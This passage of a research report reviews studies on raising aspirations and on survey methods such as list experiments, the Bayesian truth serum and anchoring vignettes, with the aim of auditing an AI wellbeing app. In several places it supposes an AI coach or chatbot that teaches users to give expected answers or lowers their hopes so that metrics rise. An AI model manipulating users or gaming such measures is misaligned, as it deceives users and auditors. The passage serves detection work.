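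These surveys can't show that high aspirations cause people to invest less. A farmer whose harvest fails has less money to invest and is further from the income she hopes for, so she would appear on the falling side of the curve even if her aspirations had no effect on how much she invested. The Philippine experiment is stronger evidence because it randomized who took the course. But it only compared people who took one course with people who didn't, so it can't trace the curve or locate its peak.

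An inverted U would also mislead an auditor who checks an aspiration index by correlating it with striving. Suppose three households hope for 1.2, 2 and 2.8 times their present income and invest 50, 100 and 50. The correlation between aspiration and investment is zero, so the auditor might conclude that the index is useless. But the first household would invest more if it sincerely aimed a little higher, as would the third if it aimed lower.

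### Kenya and the Ethiopian films

Orkin, Garlick and colleagues (2025), in *Aspiring to a better future*, obtained a very different result in a study of about 8,300 women living in poverty in 415 Kenyan villages. Their program was a single 80-minute workshop. The women watched a video about two fictional local women who set themselves higher aspirations, worked out what to do first and planned for obstacles. They then practiced the same techniques with a facilitator. In other villages, women attended a placebo workshop whose video and exercises had the same pictures and descriptions of ways to earn money, but not the inspiring life stories or the techniques for setting and planning goals. Any difference between the two groups is therefore unlikely to come from new information about business opportunities.

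Seventeen months later, aspirations were higher in the villages with the real workshop than in the placebo villages. According to the 2023 working paper, spending on productive inputs such as shop stock was also 22% higher, labor supply 5% higher and revenue 11% higher. Households consumed 4% more and owned 6% more in assets other than land. The workshop had no effect on the women's sense of control over their lives or on their mental health, so there was no sign of the discouragement that McKenzie and colleagues suspected in the Philippines.

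Orkin and colleagues also gave poor households in some of the villages cash worth about 60% of what an average household consumed in a year. Cash alone raised aspirations, work and investment about as much as cash and the workshop together. The Kenyan women apparently began to hope for more once they had more. This complicates the invented example of the man whose aspiration stayed at 60 when his income rose from 40 to 56. If he had behaved like the Kenyan women, he would have aimed higher, and his satisfaction would have risen by less. An auditor would then be wrong to suspect that somebody had inflated his stated aspiration.

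The longest follow-up comes from Doba, a poor and remote district of Ethiopia. In *The future in mind* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026), Bernard, Dercon and colleagues invited randomly chosen households in 64 villages to watch four short documentaries, an hour in total. Each was about a real person from a similar background who had escaped poverty through planning and hard work. One man, for example, saved for three years to buy a water pump. Other households watched a comedy show about rural life as a placebo, and the rest only answered the surveys. The sample included 2,112 people in 1,152 households.

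Five years after this one screening, the husbands and wives who attended reported working 28 minutes a day longer than the control group, which saw nothing. That was an increase of almost 9%. Their households were more likely to buy improved seed, fertilizer or animal feed, and they spent 36% more on schooling. They averaged 0.16 children aged 16 to 20 who had finished eighth grade, compared with 0.07 in the control group. Their stated aspirations were also higher than in both comparison groups. This increase had appeared right after the screening and at six months, but the estimates were noisier then. Bernard and colleagues think that aspirations may have grown gradually as people invested, saw results and aimed higher.

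If they are right, the higher stated aspirations were partly a consequence of striving. That would be enough for an auditor who only wants stated aspirations and striving to go together. But the Ethiopian result would then be weaker evidence that raising what people say they hope for leads them to strive.

Almost all of these outcomes are self-reported, and there is reason for caution about the time-use figures. Five years later, people who had seen the comedy show reported 30 minutes less leisure a day than those who had seen nothing. The difference is statistically significant, but the comedy is unlikely to have caused it. The extra work also looks somewhat smaller, at 19 minutes, when the documentary group is compared with the comedy group instead. However, the interviewers did not know which group a household belonged to, and inventing a child's school record would take some effort.

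In the Ethiopian data, a small number of enormous answers pulled the mean aspiration far above the median. Before the screening, the mean income people aspired to was about 22,400 dollars a year, adjusted for local prices, while the median was about 4,500. Extreme answers can also distort the aspiration index, which averages standardized answers, unless the auditor trims them as Bernard and colleagues did.

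### The same films without the effect

In *Aspiring to more?*, Leight, Gilligan and colleagues (2021) showed the same four documentaries to much poorer Ethiopians. All the households received food and cash from the country's main safety net, which covers roughly the poorest 10 to 15% of the area's population. The researchers worked within two groups of wards that were already getting extra help with earning a living, and randomly assigned 47 wards to a screening and 48 to no screening. Nine months later they asked about aspirations, schooling and savings. Across the whole evaluation, 5,258 adults answered the questions about aspirations.

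The films had no detectable effect on the income, assets or schooling that people said they hoped for. They didn't increase school enrollment or savings either. In one of the two groups, the children of invited households attended school slightly less, but Leight and colleagues are unsure whether this matters, since the other measures of schooling hardly changed.

One possible reason is that the films made little impression. According to attendance records, at least one adult from about 90% of the invited households went to a screening, but nine months later only 41% of the women and 51% of the men in those wards remembered going. In Doba, where 62% of people had watched television at most about once a year, an evening of film was probably a much bigger event.

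Another possible reason is that stated aspirations were already high. Half of the adults hoped for a university education for their eldest child, and another 45% hoped for secondary school, so answers to this question could not rise much. But the questions about income and assets had no such ceiling, and those answers did not rise either. Leight and colleagues also mention the political violence in the region at the time, which may have made it hard to plan far ahead.

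The high aspirations for schooling may be more informative to an auditor than the null result. Parents among the poorest people in rural Ethiopia were already giving almost the highest possible answer before anyone tried to influence them. A developer could claim success on such a question by choosing users who would answer that way anyway, and an auditor without a comparison group could not detect this.

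### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways to show which kinds of encouragement raise striving and which raise only stated goals, but they do make some explanations less likely.

The programs' messages may explain why their results differed. The Philippine course encouraged people to dream big, while the Ethiopian films showed people similar to the viewers doing things the viewers could also do, such as opening a shop or installing irrigation. Bernard and colleagues say they tried to avoid raising aspirations to unrealistic levels. But the films had no effect on the poorer households, so a realistic message isn't enough.

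More hours of training evidently do not guarantee more striving. The Philippine clients had up to eight hours over ten months, six times as much as the Kenyan women had, and theirs was the only program after which investment fell. Repetition could even have contributed to the fall, if each session reminded the clients how far they were from their goals. Nobody has tested the effect of repetition by giving people different amounts of the same course. Such a test would be useful because an AI coach can repeat its encouragement every day at almost no cost.

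Help with planning is a more plausible explanation, but it fits the results only partly. The Kenyan workshop taught women to choose a first step and prepare for obstacles, but participants in the Philippines also got some help with planning. They listed steps toward their dreams, and trainers encouraged them to save small amounts regularly and set business goals they could reach within a year. The Ethiopian viewers did no exercises and only saw other people planning, yet they reported more work and investment five years later.

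That leaves opportunity, which Muller, Fruttero and colleagues (2024), in *Policies for Aspirations. And Opportunities*, consider decisive. In their framework, high aspirations lead to better outcomes where people have a realistic chance of achieving them and to frustration where they don't. One of their examples is a job training program in the Dominican Republic. It raised young men's expectations of finding better work but not their employment, and their self-esteem fell. The women in the same program did end up with better jobs, and they did not become frustrated. Another example comes from slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, where some families received better houses. Their neighbors at first hoped for similar improvements and then gave up, because they came to see them as unattainable. (Muller and colleagues also write that savings fell significantly in the Philippines, but the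 original estimates don't show this.)

The Philippine households fit the framework fairly well. They reported a monthly income of 11,283 pesos and spending of 13,124, and their average savings goal was more than two and a half months' income. They would have had to cut their spending sharply to reach it. Many regretted what they spent on alcohol, tobacco and gambling, but the course did not change those habits. The Kenyan women could pursue their aspirations by working more and investing in small businesses, and research in the same region suggests that such businesses had room to grow. Ethiopia's economy was growing by almost 10% a year during the study in Doba.

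This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because whenever a program fails, one can say that the participants lacked opportunities. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure opportunities first and predict where higher aspirations will help. The experiments described here were not designed to do that.

Orkin and colleagues also suggest that a microfinance lender's clients may already have raised their aspirations because of the loans, as the Kenyan women did after receiving cash, so further training could add little. This could explain why a program has no effect, and it might also apply to the Ethiopian safety net, where people were getting transfers and other support. It is less convincing for the Philippines, because the course there seems to have reduced investment, whereas adding the workshop to the cash in Kenya did no harm.

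On balance, the size of the goal compared with what people can do about it seems the best guess for why higher stated aspirations don't always lead to more striving. If so, an AI system could raise stated aspirations without raising striving just by giving everyone the same encouragement, including people whose circumstances leave them no way to act on it.

### Measured and self-reported effort

An auditor could use a questionnaire to find out whether people are striving. Questionnaires are cheaper than bank records or school registers, and psychologists have well-established questions about diligence. *The Difference Between Saying and Doing* (Apascaritei, Demel and Radl, 2021) tested how well such questions predict real effort among 420 fifth graders in Madrid.

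The children completed three tasks that required mental effort, sometimes with a reward for good work and sometimes without. They also answered questions about four traits that researchers often use as stand-ins for effort: conscientiousness, enjoyment of thinking, belief in control over one's own life, and willingness to wait for a larger reward. Some of the answers, especially those about conscientiousness and enjoyment of thinking, were associated with more effort on the tasks. But the traits predicted effort only moderately well, and less well when there was no reward.

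These were children doing short tasks in school, so the result may not apply to adults trying to build a business or finish a degree. The traits are also more general than what an auditor would ask about, such as how many hours someone studied last week. If anything, though, the conditions favored the questionnaire, because nobody had coached the children to describe themselves as hardworking or stood to gain if they did.

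Asking people the same question twice would not show whether they act on the aspirations they state. Bernard and Taffesse repeated their aspiration questions after two weeks and found correlations between 0.77 and 0.98, which is high for a survey. A Philippine client who named the same large savings goal twice would have contributed to such a correlation even if she saved nothing toward it. The lender's accounts were more informative because they recorded what clients did, and an auditor might use similar records to check whether people are working toward their goals.

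### What choosing by stated goals would do

The organizers of these programs wanted to help people, and nobody paid them for higher survey answers. Each team tested a program it believed in, rather than trying dozens of versions and keeping the one that produced the most ambitious answers. The experiments therefore can't show how far stated aspirations would diverge from actual striving if a developer optimized for stated aspirations.

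The Philippine experiment gives a small example of how such a choice could go wrong, because it included two courses. A developer who compared them by clients' savings goals would have picked the aspirations course, since it raised goals for education by 7,116 pesos while the financial education course slightly lowered them. But the aspirations course also had the larger estimated fall in borrowing and investment, and the developer could not have seen this from the stated goals. With only two courses, and with differences between them that are not statistically significant at the 5% level, this could easily be bad luck.

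McKenzie and colleagues report no results on the clients' life satisfaction, so the experiment gives no reason to think that inflating people's goals makes them report higher wellbeing. If satisfaction depends on the gap between outcome and aspiration, as in the simple model, a client who sincerely wants to save more and doesn't manage it should become less satisfied. In Doba, where living standards rose along with aspirations, people who had seen the documentaries placed themselves about a fifth of a step higher on the ten-step best-life ladder than those who had seen nothing, but not significantly higher than those who had seen the comedy.

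If people tend to be disappointed by goals they sincerely hold, a system that has to raise both satisfaction and stated aspirations will do better by coaching people on how to answer, as the chatbot did in the invented example.

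## Evidence on teaching people the expected answer

People who give a coached answer may know it is untrue, or they may have come to believe it. Suppose Tomas and Irene use the same coaching app and both tell an auditor that they hope for an income of 60. Tomas really hopes for 44, but he has learned from the app's weekly check-ins that 60 is a good answer. Irene has typed 60 into the check-in every week for a year and now thinks she hopes for 60, although she does no more than Tomas to earn it.

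Most of the methods survey researchers use to get more honest answers either hide a person's answer from the interviewer or reward honesty. Either might get Tomas to say 44. But Irene already thinks she is being honest, so she will still say 60, and an auditor who sees her give the same answer under a stricter method may trust it more.

### Hints from the researcher

A related problem arises in economics experiments, where participants often guess what result the researcher wants and help produce it. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people to measure how large the effect can get, and gave many of them deliberate hints. The eleven tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing in a risky project and pressing two keys in turn as often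 as possible for ten minutes.

In the weak version, the researchers wrote that they expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more (or, for other participants, less) than they normally would. In the strong version, they wrote that participants would "do us a favor" by giving, investing or working more (or less). The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between people given an upward hint and people given a downward one.

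| Task | Weak hints | Strong hints |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven tasks | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Sharing money with a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Investing in a risky project | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Pressing keys without a bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Returning money to someone who trusted you with it | 0.29 | 1.06 |

In most tasks, the effect of the weak hints could be due to chance. A hint in one direction also has a smaller effect than these figures suggest, because each figure combines the effects of two opposite hints. In the sharing task, people gave away 43% of the money after a strong request for more, 25% after a strong request for less and 28% with no hint.

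De Quidt and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was meant to find. Weak and strong hints had changed these guesses by similar amounts, but the strong hints, which made an outright request, had more than four times the effect on what people did. So most people don't give an answer just because they know someone expects it, and asking outright adds a good deal to the effect. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may feel more inclined to oblige it than a participant would an unseen researcher, though these experiments can't show that.

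People also react differently to hints. In one experiment, each participant did the same task twice, the second time with a strong hint. About 65% moved in the direction of the hint, 30% didn't change and 5% moved against it.

None of the tasks concerned life satisfaction or hopes for the future, and each hint was a single sentence from a stranger. A year of coaching could have a much larger effect, or people could get tired of it. The participants actually gave the money and pressed the keys, so the hints changed their behavior as well as what they said. Without a bonus, people who were strongly asked for more effort scored 59% higher than those who were asked for less. An auditor who measured striving with a ten-minute task could therefore be misled in much the same way as one who used a questionnaire.

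De Quidt and colleagues suggest that other researchers use such hints to check their own results. An auditor could ask about hoped-for income, then repeat the question after telling half the respondents that the researchers expect high answers and the other half that they expect low ones. If the averages are 62 and 58, the average should lie between them when nobody is trying to please the researchers. This holds only if the existing pressure on respondents is weaker than the hint, which is doubtful after a year of coaching. If all the respondents were like Irene, both averages would probably be close to 60, so the narrow range would look reassuring.

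### Wanting to look good

People also adjust their answers when nobody has hinted at what to say. According to *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), social desirability bias arises when people withhold the truth for fear that others will judge or punish them. Many people admire ambition, so an app may not have to teach its users much to get ambitious answers.

Exaggeration is hard to measure because researchers rarely know the true answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, got around this by showing 133 people a list of 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asking which ones they recognized. People with no financial reason to exaggerate claimed to recognize 20% of the invented items. When the researchers offered 10 cents for every item a person recognized, while still asking for honesty,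 the figure rose to 42%. In a second experiment, with 25 cents per item, it rose from 24% to 55%.

Some of the false claims were probably careless or honest mistakes, but vanity also seems to contribute. In the second experiment, payments for honesty reduced claims by an average of 8 percentage points for world leaders, language arts and life sciences, but by only 3 points for alcohol brands and film comedies. People presumably have more reason to pretend to know world leaders than alcohol brands.

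### Practice and feedback

An app with a weekly check-in gives its users a lot of practice at answering questions about themselves. Household panels, which interview the same people year after year, offer some evidence of how practice affects answers. But everyone in a panel also gets older and lives through the same recessions, so their answers may change for reasons unrelated to practice.

Van Landeghem (2019), in *Stable Traits but Unstable Measures*, used a large British panel to separate the two. To spread the work, the panel's organizers had randomly divided the sample into 24 groups and started interviewing a new group each month for two years. In 2010, half of the groups were therefore answering for the second time and the other half for the first. Van Landeghem compared the two halves each year, using about 12,000 people who took part in all five rounds.

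More experienced respondents reported slightly lower life satisfaction. People at their second interview scored 3.4% of a standard deviation below people at their first. The drop between the second and third interviews was smaller and could be due to chance. It was 4.4% of a standard deviation between the third and fourth, and 3.1% between the fourth and fifth. Van Landeghem also compared the panel with European opinion surveys that use new respondents each time, and satisfaction in the panel fell relative to those surveys.

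Earlier work with German and Swiss panels also found lower satisfaction among experienced respondents, but a study of Australian data did not confirm it. The reasons are uncertain. People who take longer over a wellbeing question tend to give lower ratings, so experienced respondents may be considering more aspects of their lives. They may also trust the interviewer more and find it easier to admit that things are going badly, which would make their later answers more honest.

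These effects are small, but an auditor should still compare groups that have answered the same number of times. Otherwise a group could seem less satisfied than newcomers only because it had been interviewed several times before. Questions can also change what people do. Van Landeghem cites a study in which detailed questions about spending and needs in retirement led people to save less afterwards, so an auditor who asks about striving too often might affect how much people strive.

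Practice alone evidently doesn't raise reported satisfaction, at least when the interviewer has no interest in a high answer. But people's answers may change if an app responds more warmly to some than to others, as a small experiment by Weaver and Prelec suggests. They gave 27 people the same kind of list of real and invented items, said nothing about honesty and showed each person a payment after every answer. The payments favored honest answers, but the researchers didn't explain how they were calculated. As the survey went on, people claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items. They seem to have learned from the feedback alone which answers paid. The feedback taught honesty here, but an app could presumably teach other answers in the same way.

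### Coaching for school tests

The best-documented case of coaching comes from schools. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, use "score inflation" to mean a rise in test scores that is larger than the improvement in what students know. Researchers usually look for it by comparing gains on a high-stakes test, where teachers are under pressure to raise scores, with gains on a lower-stakes test of similar material. In the United States the second test is most often the National Assessment of Educational Progress, for which teachers rarely prepare their students. If a hypothetical state's average score rose by half a standard deviation on its own test but only a tenth of one on the national test, most of the gain on the state test would probably be inflation. Koretz and Béguin cite three studies, two of them by Koretz and co-authors,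 as evidence that inflation can be very large.

Koretz and Béguin describe two ways, besides cheating, that preparing for a test can inflate scores. In the first, which they call reallocation, teachers move time from topics the test leaves out to topics it includes. In the second, teachers coach students on details of the test that don't matter in themselves. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised students to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions about right triangles usually have whole-number answers. A student who follows this advice can get the marks without understanding the Pythagorean theorem.

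Koretz and Béguin express the problem with two sets of weights. The test weight of a skill is the amount by which the score changes when performance on that skill changes:

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

Here ζ is the test score and πᵢ is performance on skill i. The inference weight is how much the skill matters for the conclusion people want to draw from the score. Suppose algebra and geometry matter equally, but algebra makes up 80% of the score. If a teacher moves time from geometry to algebra, and algebra improves by 10 points while geometry falls by 10, the score rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, but students' knowledge of the whole subject is no better on average. In an aspiration index, striving has a large inference weight but a test weight of zero. Familiarity with the wording of the questions may have a large test weight even though its inference weight is zero.

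A separate second test may be unavailable in the right year or grade, and students may not try hard if they know that it doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose putting audit items into the high-stakes test itself. Some would cover material that the test normally leaves out, and others would cover the usual material in an unusual style, for instance by asking for a written answer where students expect multiple choice. If students do well on the familiar items but much worse on the audit items, their scores are probably inflated. As evidence that style matters, they cite research on an American graduate admissions test, in which mathematics questions that resembled others in both content and style were generally easier than questions that resembled them only in content.

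Deciding when to add the audit items is difficult. If the test's designers include them from the first year, they can put all the items on a common scale before anyone has had time to coach. But they have to guess what teachers will later coach, and teachers can start to notice the audit items too. If the designers wait a few years, they can read the preparation books and write items that the books don't cover. By then, however, coaching may have made the older items look easier than they are, so the comparison will miss some of the inflation. Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating several sets of audit items, or showing them to only a sample of students in the first year so that they are still new to most students in the second. An auditor of a wellbeing app would face the same choice.

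*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials of audit items. The trials used mathematics tests in three grades, where earlier research had already found score inflation, to see whether the items would detect it. In many cases the items worked as expected, even though several features of the trials made inflation harder to find.

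The school research also casts doubt on the usual way of validating a questionnaire. According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), Koretz and Hamilton showed that evidence from low-stakes testing is not enough to justify using a test for accountability. Bernard and Taffesse also tested their aspiration questions in a low-stakes setting, so the reliability they found may not hold once a developer's reward depends on the answers.

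The comparison with schools is limited because test questions have right answers and aspirations don't. A student who relies on 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 will fail on a right triangle with sides of 2, 3 and √13, so audit items can catch coached students even when they believe they understand the Pythagorean theorem. But suppose Irene says 60 when the interviewer asks about income, then describes a future house that someone with an income of 45 could afford. The auditor can tell that her answers are inconsistent, but not which one reflects her hopes. If her answers were consistent, they could reflect either real hopes or thorough coaching.

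An audit could include some questions about invented items, for which the right answers are known. For example, an interviewer could ask whether users have applied to a training program that doesn't exist. A yes would suggest that the user is exaggerating their efforts, or perhaps confusing the program with a real one, but it wouldn't show what they hope for.

### Hiding the answer

Two older techniques let people answer truthfully without revealing their answer to the interviewer. Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 app users, "Do you hope to double your income within ten years?" 400 do and say yes, 400 don't but have learned to say yes, and 200 say no, so 80% would say yes if asked directly.

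In a list experiment, the auditor randomly divides the users into two halves. One half sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same three plus "I hope to double my income within ten years". If the first half reports an average of 1.5 true statements and the second half 1.9, the difference of 0.4 means that 40% hold the hope. The interviewer can't tell who they are. (The exception is a person who reports that none of the four statements is true, so the harmless statements have to be common enough to make this rare.)

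Randomized response uses chance to hide each answer. Every user secretly rolls a die, says yes on a 1, says no on a 6 and answers truthfully on anything else. Nobody can hold a "no" against a user, since the die may have dictated it. If a share p of users hold the hope, the expected share who say yes is

1/6 + (4/6) × p

With p = 0.4 this comes to 43.3%, and the auditor can work backwards from 43.3% to 40%.

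Both techniques add noise, and Blair and colleagues treat the choice between direct and indirect questions as a trade-off between bias and variance. In this example, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for the direct answer, 2.4 for randomized response, and 5.7 for the list experiment if the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 0.9 in each half. The extra noise is worth accepting here because coaching adds 40 points to the direct answer. If coaching added only 5 points, the list experiment could easily miss it.

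Neither technique corrects for people like Irene, who believe what they say. If all 400 coached users believed their answers, the longer list would average 2.3 and 70% of the randomized answers would be yes, so both techniques would give the same 80% as the direct question. They may not help much with habit either. Hiding Tomas's answer gives him a reason to be frank if he says yes for fear of looking lazy, but he may go on saying yes in private if he does so because he has said it fifty times before.

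### Paying for honest answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, rewards honesty even though nobody can check the answers. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer then earns the score

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, so answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted score above zero.

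This works because people tend to treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose users who hope to double their income predict that 50% of users will answer "yes", users who don't predict 30%, and each group roughly knows how the other will guess. A user without that hope thinks 30% is correct but knows that some people will guess 50%, so she expects the average prediction to be too high, at about 35%. She therefore expects "yes" to score ln(0.30/0.35) = −0.15 and "no" to score +0.10. A user with the hope expects +0.26 for "yes" and −0.17 for "no". Both expect to score best by telling the truth, whether their view is common or rare.

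The theory assumes that respondents reason like good statisticians and that others are telling the truth. Weaver and Prelec tested whether the scoring works without these ideal conditions. In their first experiment, they explained that honest answers score better on average and promised $25 to the top-scoring third of participants. People then claimed to recognize 14% of the invented items, compared with 20% in the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers paid people for each answer according to its score, and the figure was 13%, compared with 24% in the control group.

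The honesty prize had a bigger effect when the researchers also paid people to exaggerate. With the prize, claims about invented items stayed at 14% in the first experiment and 16% in the second, compared with 42% and 55% among people paid only to exaggerate. Participants in the first experiment who had a chance at the prize also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, so the method might make someone like Tomas stop and think before repeating a habitual answer. However, Weaver and Prelec deliberately set the prize so that honesty was worth about twice as much as exaggeration. An auditor may not know how much a coached user stands to gain from the expected answer, in praise or otherwise.

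Coaching can also reverse the scores. Suppose an app leads 80% of users to say yes, but people underestimate its influence on others and predict 60% on average. A "yes" then scores ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 and a "no" scores ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69, so the auditor would be paying people for the coached answer. Weaver and Prelec found a mild version of this among participants whom they paid only to exaggerate. By their formula, claiming to recognize an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, and admitting ignorance only 0.08. They suggest that people who didn't admit to themselves that they were exaggerating underestimated how much others would. Among participants who could also earn money for honesty, false claims still scored badly.

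Even when the payments work, they don't correct sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, three of the twenty invented items kept unusually high recognition rates under the truth serum, almost the same as in the control group. They were the made-up grammatical term "interjunction", which 54% of people said they recognized, and two made-up films, *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* (43%) and *School for Dogs* (36%). No other invented item reached 20%. All three closely resemble something real, and Weaver and Prelec think many people honestly believed they had come across them. Irene is in a similar position. She would predict that many people share her hope, and she would say yes, expecting to be paid for her honesty.

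## Tests of anchoring vignettes and calibration questions

Anchoring vignettes let survey researchers compare people who use the same scale differently. An auditor of a wellbeing optimizer has the harder task of using them to tell whether a user's rating rose because the user's life improved or because their standard fell.

### Placing people among their own vignettes

An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows how misleading uncorrected survey answers can be. People in Kerala live longer than people elsewhere in India, but they report the most illness. In Bihar, where medical care is poor and lives are short, people report very little illness. Anyone who used these reports to decide where doctors were needed would send them to Kerala instead of Bihar. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) quote the example in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey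 Research* and propose anchoring vignettes as a remedy.

Researchers tested anchoring vignettes in China and Mexico with a question about how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five invented people, none of whom had clean drinking water. One was Alison, whose neighbors were backing an opposition candidate who had promised to fix the problem and looked likely to win. Another was Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Alison has the same amount of say whoever reads about her, so if two respondents rate her differently, they are probably interpreting the answer options differently.

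The simplest correction throws away the number a person chose for themselves and keeps only its position among that person's own vignette ratings. If y is the self-rating and z₁, z₂, …, z_J are the ratings of J vignettes, from the worst situation to the best, the position C is

- 1 if y < z₁
- 2 if y = z₁
- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂

and so on, up to 2J + 1 if y is higher than every vignette rating.

Before the correction, the 430 Chinese respondents claimed more say in government than the 551 Mexicans, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office. After the correction, the Mexicans came out ahead. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. (The surveys covered two Chinese provinces and three Mexican ones, so they don't represent the whole of either country.)

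King and colleagues conclude that the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counts as having a say. These respondents resemble the happy peasants who report satisfaction because they expect little, and in this case the vignettes revealed the low standard. An auditor would want vignettes to do roughly the same after an AI has lowered someone's hopes.

No objective test of political influence exists, so King and colleagues also checked the method on eyesight. In surveys in Slovakia and China, people said how much difficulty they had in recognizing someone across the road, and a random half also took an eye chart test. On that test, the Chinese respondents had considerably worse eyesight. The survey answers showed almost no difference between the countries before they were corrected with the vignettes, but afterward they put China behind by nearly half a standard deviation. King and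 colleagues made this comparison with a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only some respondents.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman rates her life 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and rates three vignettes 3, 6 and 8. Three vignettes give seven possible positions, and she is in position 3, between the lowest vignette and the middle one. The table shows what happens when some of her ratings change.

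| What changes | Self-rating | Vignette ratings | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 3, 6, 8 | 3 |
| She adds 2 to every rating | 6 | 5, 8, 10 | 3 |
| She judges two vignettes more harshly | 4 | 1, 3, 8 | 5 |
| Only her self-rating rises | 7 | 3, 6, 8 | 5 |

When she adds 2 to every rating, her position relative to the vignettes stays the same, and the auditor rightly gives the app no credit. The correction works because she has changed how she uses the numbers for everyone, including herself.

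A user who judges the vignettes more harshly than before appears to have moved up, even if she rates her own life the same. This can happen if vignette equivalence fails, meaning that people don't all understand a vignette as describing the same level of wellbeing. King and colleagues were concerned with differences between respondents, but in an audit the vignettes also have to mean the same to users after a year with the app as they did before.

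If a respondent's self-rating rises to 7 while her ratings of the vignettes stay the same, the auditor can't tell from the ratings alone whether her life has improved. She may instead be judging herself by an easier standard than she applies to the invented people, which violates response consistency.

Whether vignettes catch aspiration suppression depends on whether people apply the lower standard to others or only to themselves. If a chatbot convinces a man that any life with steady work and enough to eat is a good one, he will probably rate the people in the vignettes more generously too, and his own rating will hardly change relative to theirs. If it convinces him only that *he* should hope for less, his rating will rise relative to theirs. A coaching app that talks to its users about their own plans seems more likely to have the second effect.

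The position is also a coarse measure. If the woman's rating rose from 4 to 5 because her life had improved a little, she would still be in position 3. King and colleagues give a finer formula for a simplified case with two vignettes and numerical answers:

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

With a self-rating of 4 and vignettes at 3 and 6, the formula gives 1/3. The result is the same if she adds 2 to every rating, or if she starts using less of the scale and rates herself 4 and the vignettes 3.5 and 5. But the formula has the same weaknesses as the position. The result rises to 1.5 if she lowers only the vignette ratings, to 1 and 3, and to 1.33 if she raises only her self-rating, to 7.

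### When the correction makes things worse

A little algebra shows when an auditor would be better off without the vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a list of frequently asked questions on King's website, treats a self-rating as A + dₛ, where A is the person's actual level and dₛ is the distortion from how they use the scale. The vignettes supply an estimate of the distortion, dᵥ, so the corrected rating is

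A + dₛ − dᵥ

The correction helps as long as dₛ − dᵥ is closer to zero than dₛ. According to the guide, this is normally true because the same person, with the same habits, answers both kinds of question, and the correction rarely makes things worse.

For instance, if a user rates both himself and the vignettes half a point too high, his corrected rating is exactly right. If a news feed then makes the lives in the vignettes seem harder to him, and he rates them two points lower, his dᵥ becomes −1.5. His corrected rating is now two points too high, while his uncorrected rating is still only half a point too high. The guide's reassurance holds for distortions that arise on their own. But if a developer's reward depends on the corrected rating, the versions of an app most likely to be kept are those that widen the gap between dₛ and dᵥ.

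Before vignettes, political scientists used politicians as anchors, assuming that a candidate holds the same position whichever voter is asked about it. King and colleagues point out that this assumption is weaker if candidates succeed in being "all things to all people", because different voters then actually see the same candidate as holding different positions. Vignette characters are better anchors because they aren't trying to win votes, but only as long as nobody else gains from changing how people see them.

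*Anchoring Vignettes* also identifies school testing as one field where the method can't work, because some students know more than others about any question that might serve as an anchor. A wellbeing audit has the same problem if users' ratings of the vignettes depend on what an app has shown them.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Even without an AI in the picture, researchers have found that people often break one or both assumptions.

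*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, 2011) tested response consistency, the assumption that people judge themselves and others by the same standard. Members of an Internet panel described and rated their own health in five areas: sleep, mobility, concentration, breathing and mood. In a later interview they rated several vignettes, which were in fact descriptions of their own health. If people are consistent, the two sets of ratings should agree on average, and for sleep they did. In the other four areas, an analysis with few statistical assumptions pointed to a failure either of response consistency or of the experiment's own assumptions. Further modeling suggested that the experiment's assumptions might be the bigger problem. For example, a short description could easily leave out something that matters to the person. The study is therefore only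 weak evidence against response consistency.

An auditor could still use this design. If a user rates her own life 7 but an accurate description of it 5, she is probably judging herself by an easier standard than she applies to others.

*Slipping Anchor* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2009) tested both assumptions with English survey data on aging. To test vignette equivalence, the paper examined the perceived difference between any two vignettes, which shouldn't vary systematically with a person's characteristics if everyone understands the descriptions alike. It did vary, for both mobility and cognitive functioning. To test response consistency, the paper used objective measures of health to work out how people use the scale, then compared this with the scale use inferred from the vignettes. The two didn't match in either area, though cognitive functioning passed a weaker test with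 less demanding assumptions.

A test of the difference between two vignettes would miss a shift that affects all vignettes equally. In the worked example, the woman's harsher ratings of 1, 3 and 8 change the gaps between the vignettes, so an auditor might notice. If a news feed instead led her to rate them 0, 3 and 5, every rating would drop by 3 points and the gaps would stay the same. She would still appear to have moved up from position 3 to position 5. Bago d'Uva and colleagues call their test a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't establish vignette equivalence.

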